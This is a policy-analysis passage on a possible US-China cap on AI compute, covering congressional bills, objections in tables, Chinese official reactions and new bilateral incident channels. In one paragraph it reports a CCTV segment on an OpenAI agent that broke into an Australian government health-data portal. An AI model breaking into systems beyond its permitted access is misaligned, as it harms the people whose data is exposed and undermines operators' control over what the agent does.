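By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most restrictive came from opponents of superintelligence. Sanders's September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Scripps News). Like Slotkin's proposed pause, the ban would not depend on China taking similar action.

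Senators from both parties were working on a milder safety bill that they might introduce within a week, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators were considering making companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts. Their draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

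That last provision could undo California's bill. If Congress passed such a law, the federal government could block the release of a particular model, but California might lose the power to limit how much compute a company uses for self-improvement. Developers that dislike compute limits would then have good reason to support federal regulation.

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. On 19 November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for a broad AI safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer in November 2026, said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that Trump would still have to sign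 it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, which would almost certainly take many Republican votes. The new majority can hold hearings and pass bills, but for the next two years a compute cap would probably need Trump's consent.

### Which objections a reciprocal cap would meet

A cap that also bound China would answer some of these objections, but probably not most of them.

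| Objection | Who made it | Would a cap on China as well meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down would cost the US its edge over China | The Trump administration | Partly, depending on the terms |
| The danger is a "hoax" | Trump | No |
| Robust regulation is undesirable | Trump | No |
| The rules would serve the companies that propose them | Sacks | No |
| A few companies in one country would decide for everyone | Gomez | No |
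| Competition stops anyone from slowing down alone | The July signatories | Yes, if it also bound American rivals |

The objection about China has two versions. One is that the United States would fall behind if it held back alone, which a reciprocal cap addresses directly. The other is that the United States must stay ahead of China, whether or not China is also bound. An equal ceiling for each country would not meet that demand even if China complied fully, because it would let China catch up. A freeze would preserve the US lead, but China would have little reason to accept one. Trump's November condition is easier to meet than a demand to stay ahead, because parity with China would not leave the United States far behind.

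If the United States capped its developers, it would also lose some data-centre construction and some revenue from AI services, whether or not China did the same. In the version of the assurance game with unequal costs, the United States gives up 1 unit by capping alongside China and 3 by capping alone. Suppose an official thinks the domestic losses would add 2 units in either case. The table shows how sure that official would have to be that China would cap in order to support a US cap.

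| Expected loss from a disaster | Without the extra cost | With the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Would not cap at any level of confidence | Would not cap at any level of confidence |
| 2 | 75% | Would not cap at any level of confidence |
| 4 | 50% | 83% |

Inspections in China could persuade only the officials whose rows in the table contain a percentage. The others would first have to change their minds about the danger or the cost. The summer's hacking incidents may have begun to change some people's minds. Axios reports that the Hugging Face breach rattled even Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI, who said soon afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

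Whether the objection about motives holds depends on how a cap is designed. Sacks would have a point if the largest developers proposed a cap at their own current size. But if a legislature set the cap well below that size and exempted small companies from the paperwork, the largest developers would lose the most, and it would be hard to argue that they had written the rule for their own benefit.

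## How Chinese officials and developers responded, and what the two governments agreed

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Chinese officials and commentators responded to the essay as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much they object to slower development and how much to the chip controls. None of them appears to have commented on a cap on each company's compute.

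### The replies to Amodei

Two days after the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for "open and inclusive development" but did not say how fast it should go.

The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had played down calls for a slowdown the day before. But the ministry's suspicion about chips was reasonable, since in November the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

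The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published an editorial against the essay and a report quoting three researchers. The researchers spoke for themselves, though the newspaper chose whom to quote.

| Who replied | Status | What they said about the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry | Fear-mongering and confrontation serve nobody's interest |
| Commerce ministry | Official | It proves that the US wants "technological hegemony" |
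| Global Times editorial | State media | It is a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China |
| Xiang Ligang, technology policy observer | Individual | It wants China's cooperation while using chip controls to slow China down |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Individual | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models |
| Liu Shaoshan, Shenzhen institute | Individual | Talk of national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" |

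Xiao's point resembles Sacks's complaint that companies propose rules that help them. Liu's point could be a bigger problem for a per-entity cap. If a government sees its leading AI companies as strategic infrastructure, it will treat a limit on one of them as a limit on national power and bargain over it much as it would over weapons.

Xiang objects to combining a slowdown with chip controls. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, made a similar point in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" One possible answer is to license more chips to China while China keeps a cap, but Amodei did not propose such an exchange in his essay.

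### What Beijing wants instead

Xi Jinping called for shared AI rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has also called for a governance framework among Global South countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Chinese officials reject American accusations about copying. In September the commerce ministry said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

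None of this includes a compute limit, but the emphasis on open models would affect how one worked. Suppose a cap allows every developer 8 units of compute. A developer that serves its own customers might need 2 of them for that, which leaves 6 for research. A developer that publishes its models can leave the serving to other companies and spend all 8 on research, a third more. It would give up much of the revenue, but a developer with state support might not mind. So a cap on compute use would favour companies like Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, over Anthropic and OpenAI.

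Chinese officials say that AI is dangerous. Xi urged at the White House that it stay "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to move faster on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In October the state broadcaster CCTV ran an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that no country wants AI to take over.

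The same CCTV programme dwelt on American mishaps. It covered a CNN report that a US military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and that troops had begun preparing to board it. It also covered an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health-data portal. Viewers could conclude that AI is dangerous, or only that Americans are careless with it. The difference matters because China has a reason to accept a mutual cap only if it thinks its own race to build better AI adds to the danger.

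Inspections would be another obstacle. Fudan University scholars objected that a draft American export rule, which Washington withdrew in March, would have required foreign buyers with larger orders to reveal what a data centre was for, who rented it and how the models it ran were designed. They also objected that American officials might inspect servers on site and read operating logs. They called this largely "one-way" transparency and warned that data centres in other countries could become American enclaves.

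A reciprocal cap would partly meet this objection, because Chinese inspectors would have the same rights in Virginia as American inspectors had in Inner Mongolia, but it would not meet the objection about sovereignty. Even with equal access, the country with better models has more secrets to lose, so inspections might be harder for Washington to accept than for Beijing.

### How a cap looks to a country with less compute

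China could plausibly see a mutual cap as a bargain that restrains the United States while China catches up, or as a way to keep China permanently behind. The Fudan scholars lean towards the second view when they discuss American sales of weaker chips. They argue that limits on the number and performance of those chips could keep competitors in "a long-term follower position" without pushing them to make their own, as a complete ban would.

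An example with invented numbers shows when each reading is right. Suppose the largest American developer has 20 units of compute and would triple that in a year. The largest Chinese developer has 5 units and would double that under today's export controls, but would stay at 5 under tighter ones. The table compares the two developers' compute after a year.

| | Today's controls | Tighter controls |
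|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 to 10, a ratio of 6 to 1 | 60 to 5, a ratio of 12 to 1 |
| Cap of 20 on every developer | 20 to 10, a ratio of 2 to 1 | 20 to 5, a ratio of 4 to 1 |

The Chinese developer does best with a cap and today's controls. Even a cap combined with tighter controls leaves it at the same 4 to 1 disadvantage it started with, instead of the 6 to 1 it would face if nothing changed. Xiang's objection is therefore weaker than it sounds when applied to a compute cap, at least if Beijing cares mainly about the ratio. If Beijing cares about how much AI Chinese factories and hospitals can use, tighter controls would take away half of next year's supply, and a cap on the Americans would restore none of it.

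Under today's controls, the Chinese developer would reach 20 units after two years, and the cap would then limit it too. A government that expected to overtake the United States eventually would favor a cap that ended at about that point. Washington would prefer no cap until China was close, then a permanent one. The two might agree on the size of a cap but disagree about when it should start and end. A freeze at 20 and 5, by contrast, would fit the pessimistic reading.

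China's view would also depend on how an entity is defined. If Washington insisted on treating the whole Chinese industry as one state project, China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would already exceed a cap of 1.5 million by a third.

Officials in Beijing could also reasonably doubt that the United States would be content with a mutual limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

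### What Chinese developers are doing about compute

What Chinese developers buy and rent is better evidence of what they want than the views of the researchers in the Global Times report, who do not run large-model companies. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Inspur is on a US trade blacklist, but Aivres was not. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. The end users of these servers included ByteDance and Alibaba.

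Chinese companies have been much less eager to buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip and the best one the United States licenses for sale to China. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" and said the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry instead, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

These facts suggest that Chinese developers still want the best American chips but are losing interest in the second-best. If so, an American offer to license more H200s in return for a cap might not be worth much to Beijing. Access to Blackwell chips, or to data centres that use them, would be a better offer, but Washington would find it much harder to make, and in November it moved away from allowing such access.

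### From an alert system to a hotline

According to CCTV, the United States and China agreed in 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. That November their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed in principle to hold AI talks.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the discussion did not include export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which Beijing has wanted to reopen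 more consistently than any other issue.

Leaving out chips probably made a quick agreement easier, but it also excluded the main thing the United States could offer in return for a Chinese limit on compute. That omission did not matter for an alert system, which requires little of either government, but it would matter a great deal for a cap.

The Chinese side called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but did not at first say whether it accepted the proposal. Expectations for the leaders' meeting were low. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

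Xi's state visit nevertheless produced two agreements, which the White House announced in a fact sheet quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Chinese state media confirmed the channel, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but CCTV continued to call it artificial intelligence.

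Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. It was also unclear when the channel would start working. Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's global president, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), reported that Bessent said on 11 November that he hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange standards for testing large models. Officials may have opened the channel without agreeing on what to use it for.

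A hotline could help a compute cap survive, although it would not itself limit compute. In the earlier example, false alarms about cheating had a 77% chance of ending an agreement within three years. If calls over the hotline cleared up three out of four false alarms, that chance would fall to about 30%. The hotline would have to cover suspected cheating as well as accidents, and each side would have to believe at least some of what the other said.

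The channel is modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years later. Supporters of a compute cap would hope for a much shorter gap, because AI is changing far faster than missiles did.

### What changed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The American accounts of what they agreed vary.

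- Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported.
- Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

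The Chinese foreign ministry's account is more cautious. According to EconoTimes, the ministry said that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism. An agreement to write rules together would be a large step, but this was probably a statement of goodwill, because Trump himself said the leaders had not defined the guardrails, and he opposed global regulation of AI on the same day.

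The military commitment is clearer and goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how armed forces use AI, not how much computing power companies build. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector can't easily tell afterwards whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it, whereas chips in a building can be counted.

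Three days before the meeting, the United States announced the new restrictions on chips and rented computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. So although the two governments now talk about the dangers of AI, they still deal with compute through American restrictions that China opposes rather than through limits both accept.

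### Pressure on other countries

Washington has also been trying to stop other countries from joining China's AI framework. In August, Reuters revealed a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The letter does not name China, but it implies that the signatories cannot belong to both groups. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the text would change.

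Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Its terms are not binding, but it encourages members to coordinate their export controls. Kazakhstan, which has minerals used in advanced chips, joined in June and then joined the Chinese framework too. It is the only country known to belong to both, and its decision alarmed the US government.

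A cap that named only the United States and China would soon have to include these countries, because developers could otherwise move their computing to data centres there. If every country had to choose a side, each group could still apply the same cap to its own members. But China would be less likely to trust a count of chips in countries that had promised Washington to stay out of China's framework, and the United States would have the same doubts about China's partners. Countries that belonged to both groups might be useful hosts for inspectors.

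### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

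The companies matter more than the countries because OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for just under half of the compute that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If the signatories added a compute limit, it would cover a substantial share of frontier development even if the US government did not take part. But it would leave out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer, and an agreement among competitors to limit their compute would face problems under American antitrust law.

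Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is closer to what Xi has asked for than to what Trump will accept. The framework could eventually include a compute limit, but a text that nearly 200 governments could approve in a year would probably be vague.

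| Step | Do both the US and China accept it? | Distance from a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | Sets no limit, but could help to settle accusations of cheating |
| AI dialogue | Yes | Could discuss a limit, but its stated purpose is to exchange views |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Yes, according to Bessent | Limits how armed forces use AI, not how much compute anyone has |
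| "Minimum guardrails" | Yes, according to Trump | Undefined |
| Paris Call | No, neither signed | Testing and alerts, with no common limit |
| UN framework | No, it is still a proposal | Not yet written |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they wanted to move towards a cap, they could begin by telling each other how many AI chips their countries have. China would have to decide whether to include smuggled chips in its count.
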